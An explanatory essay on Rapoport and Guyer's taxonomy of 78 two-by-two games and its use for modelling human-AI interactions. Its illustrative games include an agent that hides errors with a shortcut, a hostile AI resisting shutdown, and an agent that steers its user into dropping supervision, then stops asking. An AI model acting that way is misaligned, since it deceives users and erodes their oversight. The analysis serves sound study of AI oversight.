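# Classifying human-AI interactions with Rapoport and Guyer's taxonomy of two-player games, and what the labels hide

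## Ordinal games and the question of who benefits

A two-by-two game is the simplest model in game theory, the mathematics of interdependent decisions. Two parties each choose one of two actions, and the result for each depends on both choices. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have used these games to model foreign policy, environmental treaties and cooperation in the laboratory. In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published a taxonomy that lists and classifies all 78 games that can arise when each party ranks the four possible results from worst to best without ties.

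AI researchers also use these models. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking its own actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, so its user faces something like another player. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety test for AI models, sorts risky scenarios into types of two-by-two game and records which action a model chooses in each. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) pairs simulated humans with AI agents in the best-known of these games. Since a complete list of the games exists, one might naturally look there for a name for the interaction between a person and an AI agent, and hope to learn from the name who benefits more.

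### Reading a payoff table

In these games, each of two players picks one of two actions without seeing the other's pick, so there are four possible outcomes. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. A full description therefore takes eight numbers, as Marris, Gemp and colleagues note in *Visualizing 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2024), and a payoff table sets them out in four cells. A payoff covers everything the player cares about. If a suspect would hate to betray a friend, the payoff already includes that dislike, so it would be a mistake to fill in the table with years in prison and add loyalty afterwards.

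The most famous of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discovered it in 1950, and A. W. Tucker came up with the story, as Kopelman recounts in *Tit for Tat and Beyond*, a tribute to Rapoport. In the story, police question two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for giving evidence against the other. A suspect cooperates with the other suspect by keeping quiet and defects by giving evidence. The payoffs below are ranks, from 4 for a player's best outcome to 1 for the worst, with the row player's rank first.

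| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Labelling the four payoffs makes this table easier to compare with others. T (temptation) is a player's payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) for joint cooperation, P (punishment) for joint defection and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T=4, R=3, P=2 and S=1.

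If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning it is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The same is true for the column player, so two players who each follow their own interest both defect and end up in the bottom right cell.

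That cell is also a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that neither player can improve on by changing only their own action. A game's equilibria can be found by checking each cell. A player who switches alone from 2, 2 gets 1 instead. From 3, 3, either player can get 4 by defecting, and in the other two cells, the player who cooperated can go from 1 to 2 by defecting. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has only one equilibrium. The game is interesting because this equilibrium is Pareto-inferior, which means that another outcome, here 3, 3, is better for both players.

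Stag Hunt looks more cooperative. It comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=1. The only change from the Prisoner's Dilemma is that the top two ranks have traded places, but it removes the dominant action. Stag is the better choice against a stag hunter and hare against a hare hunter. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and the one with the hares is Pareto-inferior. (The strict ranking asks slightly more than the story supplies, since a hare hunter presumably does not mind what the other one catches.)

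A player might still hunt hare because its worst payoff is 2, while the worst payoff from hunting stag is 1. The larger of these, 2, is the player's security level, the best payoff the player can guarantee whatever the other does. Game theorists also call it the maximin payoff, because it is the maximum of the minimum payoffs.

So a player has to weigh trust against safety, and the table doesn't determine which they will choose. In the one-off Stag Hunt simulations of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, most pairings that included a simulated human settled on stag, while two AI agents paired with each other settled on hare.

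Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. In the game, swerving counts as cooperating.

| Chicken | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, the ranks are T=4, R=3, S=2 and P=1, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the bottom two exchanged. Joint defection, the expected result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is now the worst outcome for both players. Chicken has two equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. The security level is again 2, which a driver can guarantee by swerving. If both swerve, each gets 3, which is better than the guaranteed 2, but this is not an equilibrium because either could get 4 by driving on instead.

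### Ranks and utilities

The numbers in these three tables are ordinal payoffs. They give the order in which a player prefers the outcomes, but not the distances between them. Replacing 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 2, 3, 1000, or with any other four numbers in the same order, would not change the information in the table. Ranks are enough to identify a dominant action, an equilibrium or a Pareto-inferior outcome, because each check only requires knowing which of two payoffs to the same player is larger. They are also enough to identify the action that secures the maximin payoff, as long as players choose a single action rather than randomizing.

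Ranking the payoffs also reduces an endless variety of games to a finite number. In the procedure that *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) sets out, each player's smallest payoff becomes 1, the next smallest becomes 2, and so on. Games whose payoff tables match after this step count as the same game. The 1966 taxonomy relies on this step because it considers only the order of each player's payoffs, as *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) explains.

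There is also a practical case for using ranks. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which each could attack or do nothing. The instructions only ranked the outcomes, with attacking alone best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while under attack. This is the ranking of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chupilkin left out numerical payoffs because they bring in an arbitrary scale and may encourage a model to do arithmetic on a particular set of figures. Numerical payoffs raise the same worry with people, since most of us can rank four outcomes but few could defend the claim that one is worth 2.7 times another.

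Ranks alone, however, cannot determine which choice is better when a player faces risk. Suppose a player can either take the second-best outcome for certain or toss a coin for the best or the worst. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 2.5 on average, so the certain outcome, at 3, is better. Cubing every payoff gives 64, 27, 8 and 1, which leaves the ranks unchanged, but the toss is now worth 32.5 on average and is better than the certain outcome, at 27.

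The player needs cardinal payoffs here, numbers whose differences mean something. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose joint work founded game theory as a discipline in 1944, showed how to derive them from choices among gambles. Their method assigns 1 to a player's best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of an outcome in between is the chance of getting the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the player finds exactly as good. If someone finds joint cooperation as good as a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 10 per cent chance of the worst, its utility for that person is 0.9. For another person with the same ranking, the matching chance might be 40 per cent, which makes the utility 0.4. If a player's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the player always prefers the gamble with the higher average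 utility.

These utilities allow much less freedom than ranks do. Multiplying all of a player's utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves every choice among gambles unchanged, but cubing them can change those choices. Marris and colleagues point out that this kind of rescaling and shifting also preserves a game's equilibria, including those in which players randomise. Stag Hunt has one randomised equilibrium besides the two equilibria already described. With the payoffs in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, each player hunts stag half the time in this equilibrium, but other payoffs with the same ranks can change that proportion.

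A player who is unsure what the other will do is choosing between gambles. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, this uncertainty does not affect the choice, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. In Stag Hunt and Chicken it can affect the choice, and the ranks alone do not determine what a player should do. Neither ranks nor utilities can be compared between players. Each player's scale has its own zero and unit, so a 4 for a person and a 4 for an AI agent do not stand for equal benefits.

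### The list of 1966

Rapoport (1911–2007) trained in Vienna as a concert pianist, took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Chicago in 1941 and, after war service, went into mathematical biology. According to Kopelman, his first scientific papers dealt with parasitism, in which one species benefits and the other is harmed, and symbiosis, in which both benefit. In 1955 he joined the University of Michigan as one of the first three faculty members of its Mental Health Research Institute, where he turned to the study of war, peace and conflict. Guyer was also at the institute when the two published *2 × 2 games played once* (1972).

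Williams summarises their 1966 paper, *A Taxonomy of 2x2 Games*, as an exact count, a complete listing and a classification. In 1976, Rapoport and Guyer published a fuller treatment with David Gordon in a book on what Kopelman calls "the 78 species of the simplest conceivable games". Experimenters of the time had concentrated on a few famous games, above all the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the taxonomy also included every other possible ranking.

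That completeness is much of the taxonomy's appeal for someone studying humans and AI agents. *GT-HarmBench* works with six types: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt, Coordination, No Conflict and Bach or Stravinsky (in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match). It took scenarios from an existing collection of AI risks and used a language model to pick out those that fit one of the types. A scenario that fits none of the six has no label, but the list of 78 covers every scenario in which both players can strictly rank the four outcomes. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) used all 78 games as a benchmark for AI because a complete set supports more general conclusions than a handful of examples.

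The list is also easy to use. *A Game Theory Based Information and Decision Support System* (Maurer, 2025) describes Anatol, a website named after Rapoport where anyone can enter two players' rankings and get an analysis that starts from the 1966 taxonomy. The list is short enough to study whole because each player has only two actions. Williams, then a mathematics student at Portland State University, calculated that there are close to two billion strictly ranked games when each player has three.

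The list covers every strict ranking of four outcomes, but that is far from covering every situation. A person who spends an afternoon working with an AI agent makes many choices, sees some of the agent's choices before making the next, and may be indifferent between two of the results. It is therefore unclear whether the list can label such interactions, and whether we could tell from the label who benefits.

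Rapoport and Guyer's classes call for caution on the question of who benefits, because they sort games by strategic properties rather than by benefit. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* lists the four basic properties as dominance, maximin, Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficiency (the absence of any outcome that is better for both players). The taxonomy uses these to predict which outcome two players will reach, and whether either has the motive and the means to upset it. Maurer writes of games that result in win-win, win-lose or lose-lose relationships, but the taxonomy does not divide its 78 games along those lines.

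Rapoport had the vocabulary to describe who benefits, from parasitism and symbiosis onwards. A year after the taxonomy, Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, described four symmetric games by what happens when one player departs from the expected outcome. In Chicken, the driver who stops swerving while the other still swerves is an exploiter, who gains while the other loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player who alone stops defecting is a martyr, who loses while the other gains. But these gains and losses are measured from the outcome that the theory predicts, and without that baseline, the ranks cannot replace it. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma get their second-worst outcome of the four. The table is the same whether that outcome leaves them better off than if they had never dealt with each other or ruins them both.

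## Writing a human-AI interaction as a two-by-two game

An analyst must write an interaction as a table before looking it up among the 78 games. This involves choosing a human player, giving each side two actions, describing the four outcomes and ranking them for each side. Each step requires judgement, and different choices can produce different games from the same interaction.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent can be Careful and repair the cause, or take a Shortcut, such as hiding the error message. The user can Trust the result and use it, or Check it first. The ranks below are invented for illustration, and the user's rank comes first.

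| Trust or Check | AI is Careful | AI takes a Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Human Trusts** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Human Checks** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |

The user most wants a sound repair without having to check it (4). Checking a sound repair takes some time (3). Catching a shortcut takes more, because the repair still has to be done (2), and missing one leaves a hidden fault in the program (1). The AI's ranks stand for a score that rises when the user accepts the work and falls with the time the work takes. A shortcut that the user accepts scores highest (4), followed by careful work that the user accepts without checking (3). A user who checks asks for small changes even to careful work, which lowers the score (2), and a shortcut that the user rejects scores lowest (1).

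### The players and their actions

The human player here is a user. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, also pair a user with a program, which controls access to information, entertainment or purchases. They point out that designers build such a program to favor some of the user's choices over others, so it makes sense to give it payoffs of its own. Salib and Goldstein (2026) instead set humans in general against artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do most of what people can do, and argue that current law leaves the two sides in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

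The developer, who can retrain or withdraw a model, and the state, which can restrict it, fall between these two. Whoever fills the human role must be able to take the actions in the table. A user can decide to check a repair, but nobody can decide on behalf of humanity to stop AI research, because many companies and governments pursue it independently. A table with "humanity" as a player therefore assumes a degree of joint control that people may not have.

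Some games about AI have no AI player. In one scenario in *GT-HarmBench*, a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over limits on autonomous weapons. The language model advises the minister, but the payoffs belong to the two states, so a label for the game describes a contest between governments.

Two players may also be too few. The essay *From Conflict to Coexistence* calls for models of humans and AGIs with more players and more options than all-out attack or complete passivity. *GT-HarmBench* suggests treating a two-player game as a slice of a larger game, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. Holding it fixed is reasonable for a user and an agent during one task, but less so for two AI companies whose race changes what regulators do.

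The two actions also have to cover a range of behaviour, and the ranks depend on what each action includes. "Check" could mean running every test or glancing at the result. If a glance misses most shortcuts, a user who checks a shortcut loses time and usually still ends up with the hidden fault. Check/Shortcut then becomes the user's worst outcome and Trust/Shortcut the second worst, which makes trusting a dominant action. If the user reads a log of the agent's work before deciding whether to check, the game has two stages, and a single two-by-two table no longer describes it.

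A quicker method is to start from a named game. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply models of competition and cooperation among living things to humans and AI, including Hawk-Dove, the biologists' version of Chicken. This lets the analyst use known results, but it also assumes how each player ranks the outcomes. The analyst still has to show that the people and the AI in question rank them that way.

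### Run or Shut Down

In *Games between humans and AIs*, DeCanio (2018) instead ranked the four outcomes for each side in several ways. In these games, an advanced AI is either Benign or Hostile, and a human either Runs it or Shuts it Down. DeCanio looked up the resulting games in a later catalogue by Robinson and Goforth, which arranges the two-by-two games in a kind of periodic table.

The equilibria depend on the players' rankings, and some games have more than one. A strongly risk-averse human shuts the AI down. In three of the games, the equilibrium is Hostile/Shut Down even though both players rank Benign/Run higher. The following illustrative ranks have this structure, with the human's rank listed first.

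| Run or Shut Down | AI is Benign | AI is Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Human Runs it** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Human Shuts it Down** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Hostile is the AI's dominant action. It gives the AI 4 instead of 3 if the human runs it, and 2 instead of 1 if the human shuts it down, perhaps because a hostile AI has some chance of resisting. The human does better to shut down a hostile AI than to run it. Both players then get 2, whereas Benign/Run would have given the human 4 and the AI 3.

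This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only one side has to change. The human would run a benign AI, since 4 is better than 3, so a reliable guarantee of benign behaviour would be enough to reach the better outcome. DeCanio draws the same conclusion about the games in which both sides could improve on the equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player guaranteed cooperation, the other would still do better by defecting.

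DeCanio also considered an AI that cares only about its own survival. Such an AI is indifferent between Benign and Hostile, so its ranking contains ties and the game is not among the 78. In DeCanio's analysis, the human shuts it down unless running a benign AI is the human's favourite outcome, in which case Benign/Run is an equilibrium. If the human would shut down a hostile AI, Hostile/Shut Down is an equilibrium as well, because an indifferent AI gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

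The illustrative Run/Shut Down table has the same ranks as the Trust/Check table, except that the AI's two lowest ranks are swapped. Because of this swap, an agent that expects a check does better to be careful, while an AI that expects a shutdown does better to be hostile. Choosing between the tables therefore requires knowing which of its two worst outcomes the AI prefers. DeCanio concedes that nobody can know in advance the preferences of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. Experiments could at least investigate the preferences of today's models, but researchers would first have to decide what the ranks refer to.

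### What an AI's payoff can mean

The ranks on the AI's side of the table could describe at least four things. The first is training reward, the score that a training process uses to adjust a model's behaviour. The second is the preferences that researchers infer from the model's choices. The third is the interest of the developer, who decides what the model is for. The fourth is the AI's welfare, meaning what is good or bad for the AI itself, if anything is.

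These can disagree. The next table uses the user's ranks from the Trust/Check example and gives three illustrative sets of ranks for the AI.

| Outcome | User | AI: score | AI: choices | AI: developer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust/Careful** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Trust/Shortcut** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Check/Careful** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Check/Shortcut** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The score column repeats the original example, in which the agent's better action depends on whether the user checks. The choices column describes a model that avoids laborious work whenever it can, which makes Shortcut dominant. In the last column, the developer wants satisfied customers and fears hidden faults as much as the user does. Careful is now dominant, and both sides rank Trust/Careful first. The same agent doing the same job is thus in three different games. (If the developer is also the human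 player, the last column is not available, because the developer would then be playing both sides.)

The table has no column for the AI's welfare because we have no evidence to fill one in. If an AI has no welfare, all four outcomes are equally good for it, so they can't be strictly ranked. If it does have welfare, we would still need to know whether being checked, or taking shortcuts, is good or bad for it. A table built on training reward can show that an agent gets a high score, but a high score may not benefit anyone.

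### Measuring what models prefer

Researchers have made the most progress with inferred preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. Since a model's answer can depend on which option comes first, the team presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

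They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their method treats the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Equal means give a probability of one half, and the further μ(x) lies above μ(y), the more reliably the model chooses x. If one set of means predicts most of the choices, the model behaves as if it had a single ranking.

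The larger models came close to this. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. On open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against treating a reward model, which scores answers during training, as a description of the language model's own values.

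A two-by-two game has four outcomes, which make six pairs to compare, and six consistent answers would give a strict ranking from 1 to 4. But a model that is forced to choose will give an answer even if it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that the options were equal or that it depends, and these neutral answers made up 48.2 to 100 per cent of stated preferences, depending on the model. This shows that a strict ranking may come from the form of the question. It does not show that the models lack preferences, because "it depends" can be a sensible answer to a question with too little detail.

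The setting also affects the answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices as part of different jobs, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories held, but the order within a category often changed. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. The order within a category matters more for a game like Trust/Check, because its four outcomes are all versions of the same event. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) predicts a model's choices from several orderings instead of one, which would mean that a single model could need several tables.

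A more basic doubt is whether these rankings guide what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. Simply telling the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

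In game theory, a payoff is supposed to explain a player's choice, so this result counts against filling a payoff table with questionnaire answers. It does not rule out preferences that show up in other ways. The prizes were distant events, such as lives saved in a particular country, and a model might be insensitive to those but still favour some kinds of work over others.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested preferences over work by making 20 models carry out the task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues note that training often rewards models for doing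 tedious tasks, so reward does not easily explain the aversion. This is some evidence that the score and choices columns can differ. However, the models were openly choosing between two permitted tasks, and an agent that prefers a short job may still do a long one properly. The experiment also does not settle anything about welfare, because the team deliberately studied dispositions to choose and left aside whether AIs feel anything.

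For some purposes, a complete ranking may not be desirable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers an agent that should shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. The paper's analysis calls for agents that can handle incomplete preferences, where the agent neither prefers one of two outcomes nor finds them equally good. Ranks from 1 to 4 cannot express this. In every strict Run/Shut Down table, the AI prefers Run to Shut Down or the reverse, given its own behaviour, so an AI designed to have no such preference falls outside the taxonomy.

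### Sorting 1,612 risks into six games

DeCanio wrote out a handful of games by hand, and *GT-HarmBench* automated the work. It used the language model GPT-5.1 to select the entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository that involve several parties whose choices affect one another. Excluding failures of a single actor and purely technical faults left 604 strategic risks, or 37.5 per cent of the 1,612 entries. GPT-5.1 then labelled whether each of the six games fit each risk, which produced 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game, a mean of 3.01 games per risk.

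GPT-5.1 next wrote a scenario for every pair, with payoffs in the order the game requires. It then graded the scenarios for realism and for fit with the intended game, and 1,535 passed. As a check, two members of the research team read 30 of them without the payoffs and named the game in each. They agreed on 26, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (this measure of agreement corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1).

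This high agreement applies to the finished scenarios. GPT-5.1 wrote each one to fit a particular game, and the readers could tell which game it was. The figure does not measure whether two people who read the original description of a risk would assign it to the same game. Judging by the mean of 3.01, they often would not. That mean is partly due to the instructions, which told the model to "be generous about game fit", but one risk can also reasonably fit several games because a short description rarely contains a full ranking.

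In a race between two states to build autonomous weapons, holding back counts as cooperating. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each state's best outcome is to gain a lead and its worst is to hold back alone. It is Chicken if racing on both sides would probably end in war, and each state fears war even more than falling behind. It is a Stag Hunt if both states would rather have a shared limit than a lead, but still fear holding back alone. The phrase "autonomous weapons race" fits all three games, so the choice of label depends on assumptions about what each side wants. Someone who calls a risk a Prisoner's Dilemma should be able to state those assumptions.

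The choice of games also limits what the procedure can find. All six are symmetric, meaning the players face the same choices and swapping their roles leaves the game unchanged. In one of them, Coordination, both matching outcomes are equally good, and these ties exclude it from the strict list. *GT-HarmBench* defends the restriction to symmetric games by arguing that asymmetric games mix the problem of whether to cooperate with differences in power or information. For example, a regulator and a company differ in power, but each may also be unsure whether to cooperate with a party it cannot predict.

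This defence works better for two rival companies than for a person and an AI agent. A user who checks work and an agent that does it have different actions and different preferences over the outcomes, and *GT-HarmBench* lists human oversight of AI among the asymmetric situations it does not fully capture. The restriction to symmetric games also excludes every game without a stable outcome. In a strictly ranked symmetric game, if each player would gain by switching away from either matching outcome, then neither would gain by switching away from a mismatched one, so at least one outcome is always an equilibrium. Oversight can have no stable outcome, because workers who expect an inspection take care, inspectors who expect careful work stop inspecting, and workers who expect no inspection stop taking care.

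Only 12 of the 78 games are symmetric. The Trust/Check game is not one of them, because no cell in its table contains a pair of equal numbers. A symmetric game has at least two such cells, since the players receive equal ranks whenever they choose the same action.

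## Finding the game among the 78

Rapoport and Guyer's list leaves out any table that differs from one of its entries only in layout. The Trust/Check table may therefore look different from its entry, so anyone looking it up needs to know which differences between tables count.

### From 576 tables to 78 games

A player can rank four outcomes without ties in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Any ranking for one player can occur with any ranking for the other, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 tables.

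Many of these are the same game drawn differently. Moving Check to the top row and Trust to the bottom doesn't change the game, and neither does swapping the AI's two columns. Each game therefore has four layouts: the original, and those with the rows, the columns, or both swapped. Without ties the four layouts always differ, so dividing 576 by 4 leaves 144 games.

Rapoport and Guyer also let the players trade places, so a table and its mirror image count as one game. A symmetric game is its own mirror image. If both players list their actions in the same order, there are 24 symmetric tables, because the row player's ranking fixes the column player's. Reversing that order for both players gives another table for the same game, so there are 12 symmetric games. The other 132 form 66 pairs of mirror images, which brings the total to 12 + 66 = 78. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space,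 and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* reports the same breakdown.

Some papers give totals other than 78. *Playing repeated games with large language models* uses 144 games, which counts mirror images separately. Allowing ties raises the count to 726. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* traces that figure to later work by Guyer and Hamburger (1968) and by Fraser and Kilgour (1986), but *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (2012) credits it to Rapoport and Guyer's 1966 paper and mentions 78 only in a footnote.

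Merging mirror-image games hides which position the human holds and which the AI holds. A person checking an AI's repair and an AI checking a person's repair can be in the same game, with the positions reversed. For the 66 asymmetric games, a label is incomplete until the analyst adds the human's position.

The names of the actions disappear too. In the story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting means giving evidence, which is what the police want. Two AI agents that could report each other's misconduct might rank the outcomes the same way as the prisoners, and their human overseer would then want both to defect.

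### The natural outcome

Most of Rapoport and Guyer's classes depend on a game's natural outcome, the result their rules predict. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* lists four rules, and the first one that applies determines the natural outcome.

1. If both players have a dominant action, both choose it.
2. If only one player has a dominant action, that player chooses it and the other player chooses the best reply to it.
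3. If neither player has one and the game has exactly one Pareto-efficient outcome, that outcome is the natural one.
4. Otherwise, each player chooses the maximin action, the one whose worst result is less bad.

The third rule covers fewer games than it seems to. In a strict game, a player's favourite outcome is always Pareto-efficient, because every other outcome is worse for that player. So if the game has only one efficient outcome, it must be both players' favourite.

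The row player has a dominant action if the same row is better in both columns, which happens in half of the 24 rankings. Of the 144 games, 36 therefore have two dominant actions, 72 have one and 36 have none. Merging mirror images reduces these numbers to 21, 36 and 21. In six of the 21 games without a dominant action, the players share a favourite outcome, so the third rule applies. The fourth rule applies to the other 15.

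The rules assume different things about the players. A player with a dominant action needs no view of the other player. To choose the best reply under the second rule, a player must know the other's ranking well enough to spot the dominant action. The third rule assumes that each player counts on the other to go for the shared favourite, while the fourth assumes that both prepare for the worst. No single theory of rational choice underlies all four, so the natural outcome is better understood as a reasonable convention. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* treats it as a prediction only in stable games, because in the others the players have reasons to move away from it.

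### The ten classes

A game's class depends on how many equilibria it has, how many players get their best result at the natural outcome, and whether a dissatisfied player, meaning one who gets less than a 4, can do anything about it. The table condenses the ten definitions in *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives*.

| Class | Equilibria | Satisfied players | Further condition |
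|---|---|---|---|
| **Absolutely stable** (no conflict) | One or two | Both | None |
| **Stable** | One | One | The other player can neither threaten nor force a change |
| **Threat-vulnerable** | One | One | The other player can only threaten |
| **Force-vulnerable** | One | One | The other player can only force |
| **Unstable** | One | One | The other player can do both |
| **Strongly stable** | One | Neither | Neither player can threaten or force a change |
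| **Strongly stable with deficient equilibrium** | One | Neither | As above, but another outcome is better for both |
| **Two equilibria with equilibrium outcome** | Two | One | The natural outcome is one of the equilibria |
| **Two equilibria without equilibrium outcome** | Two | Neither | The natural outcome is not an equilibrium |
| **Cyclic** | None | At most one | None |

The absolutely stable class contains 21 games. With the shared favourite in the top left cell, each player can rank the other three outcomes in six ways, which makes 36 tables. Six are symmetric, and the other 30 form 15 pairs, where each pair is the same game with the players swapped. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* divides its benchmark the same way, into 21 games without conflict and 57 with it.

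Of those 57, nine are cyclic and six, including Chicken, have two equilibria. In Chicken, neither driver has a dominant action and no outcome is best for both, so under the fourth rule both swerve, an outcome that is not an equilibrium. The remaining 42 games have a single equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only game in the class "strongly stable with deficient equilibrium".

In their 1976 book, Rapoport, Guyer and Gordon suggest another way to group the 78 games, into 24 classes, according to Bárány, Lee and Shubik in *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*.

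Stag Hunt is an absolutely stable game. Neither hunter has a dominant action, so the first two rules do not apply. Joint stag hunting gives both hunters a 4 and is the only Pareto-efficient outcome, so the third rule makes it the natural outcome. The game is classed as absolutely stable because both hunters are satisfied with that outcome.

The result depends on the order of the rules. If the maximin rule came third, both hunters would go for hare and the natural outcome would be 2, 2. Like Stag Hunt, five other games in the class have a second equilibrium that is worse for both players. In five of these six games, including Stag Hunt, the maximin rule would lead at least one player away from the shared favourite.

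"No conflict" thus accurately describes what the players want most, but does not reliably predict whether they will get it. Suppose a company and an AI agent both do best if the company grants access to its systems and the agent uses that access well. The label "absolutely stable" would apply even if each had good reason to hold back for fear that the other would. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* acknowledges that the class alone does not predict choices in Stag Hunt, which also depend on the sizes of the payoffs and what each player expects of the other.

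### Threats and forced moves

The two tables below illustrate the difference between threat-vulnerable and force-vulnerable games. Their ranks are invented, with the human's listed first.

In the first example, a user orders a report from an AI agent and pays by the word. The agent's score depends mainly on whether the user reads the report and, to a lesser extent, on its length.

| Read or Ignore | AI writes a Long report | AI writes a Short report |
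|---|---|---|
| **Human Reads it** | 3, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Human Ignores it** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Both players have a dominant action, and the natural outcome is Read/Long. This satisfies the agent but not the user, who would prefer a short report. The user can threaten to ignore any long report. An agent that believes the threat expects a payoff of 2 for a long report and 3 for a short one, so it writes a short one and the user gets a payoff of 4.

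Ignoring the report would not work, because the agent would still do better with a long one. The game is therefore threat-vulnerable but not force-vulnerable. Carrying out the threat would also reduce the user's own result from 3 to 1, which gives the agent some reason to doubt it. That doubt does not affect the label, because threat-vulnerability depends only on whether the satisfied player would rather give in than suffer the threatened move.

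In the second example, which concerns supervision, the user wants exactly one safeguard, either watching the agent's work or being asked about each decision, because having both is tedious and having neither is dangerous. The agent's score rises mainly when the user does not watch it work, and a little when it does not stop to ask.

| Supervise or Delegate | AI Proceeds | AI Asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Human Supervises** | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |
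| **Human Delegates** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Proceeding is dominant for the agent, and the user's best reply is to supervise. At this natural outcome the user gets 4 and the agent gets 2. If the agent starts asking about everything, the user's payoff falls to 2. Delegating would raise it to 3, so the user stops supervising. By moving first, the agent has forced a change that gives it 3 instead of 2.

The game is force-vulnerable but not threat-vulnerable. A threat would fail because giving in would require the user to delegate to an agent that proceeds without asking, which is the user's worst outcome.

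Once the user has delegated, the agent can gain again by no longer asking, which gives it a 4 and leaves the user with a 1. Rapoport and Guyer's analysis does not include this step because they considered only one move ahead. Otherwise, the chain of moves and countermoves could go on forever. This limit is sensible for sorting games, but a person deciding how closely to watch an agent should probably think about the next move as well.

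If the dissatisfied player has both means available, the game is unstable. An example is the version of Trust/Check in which "Check" means a glance, provided that the AI's ranks stay the same. That assumption is generous, since a glance that misses most shortcuts may not deter the AI from taking them. In this version, trusting is dominant for the user, and the AI's best reply is a shortcut, which gives the user 2 and the AI 4. The user can threaten to check unless the AI is careful, or can start checking, which makes careful work the AI's better choice.

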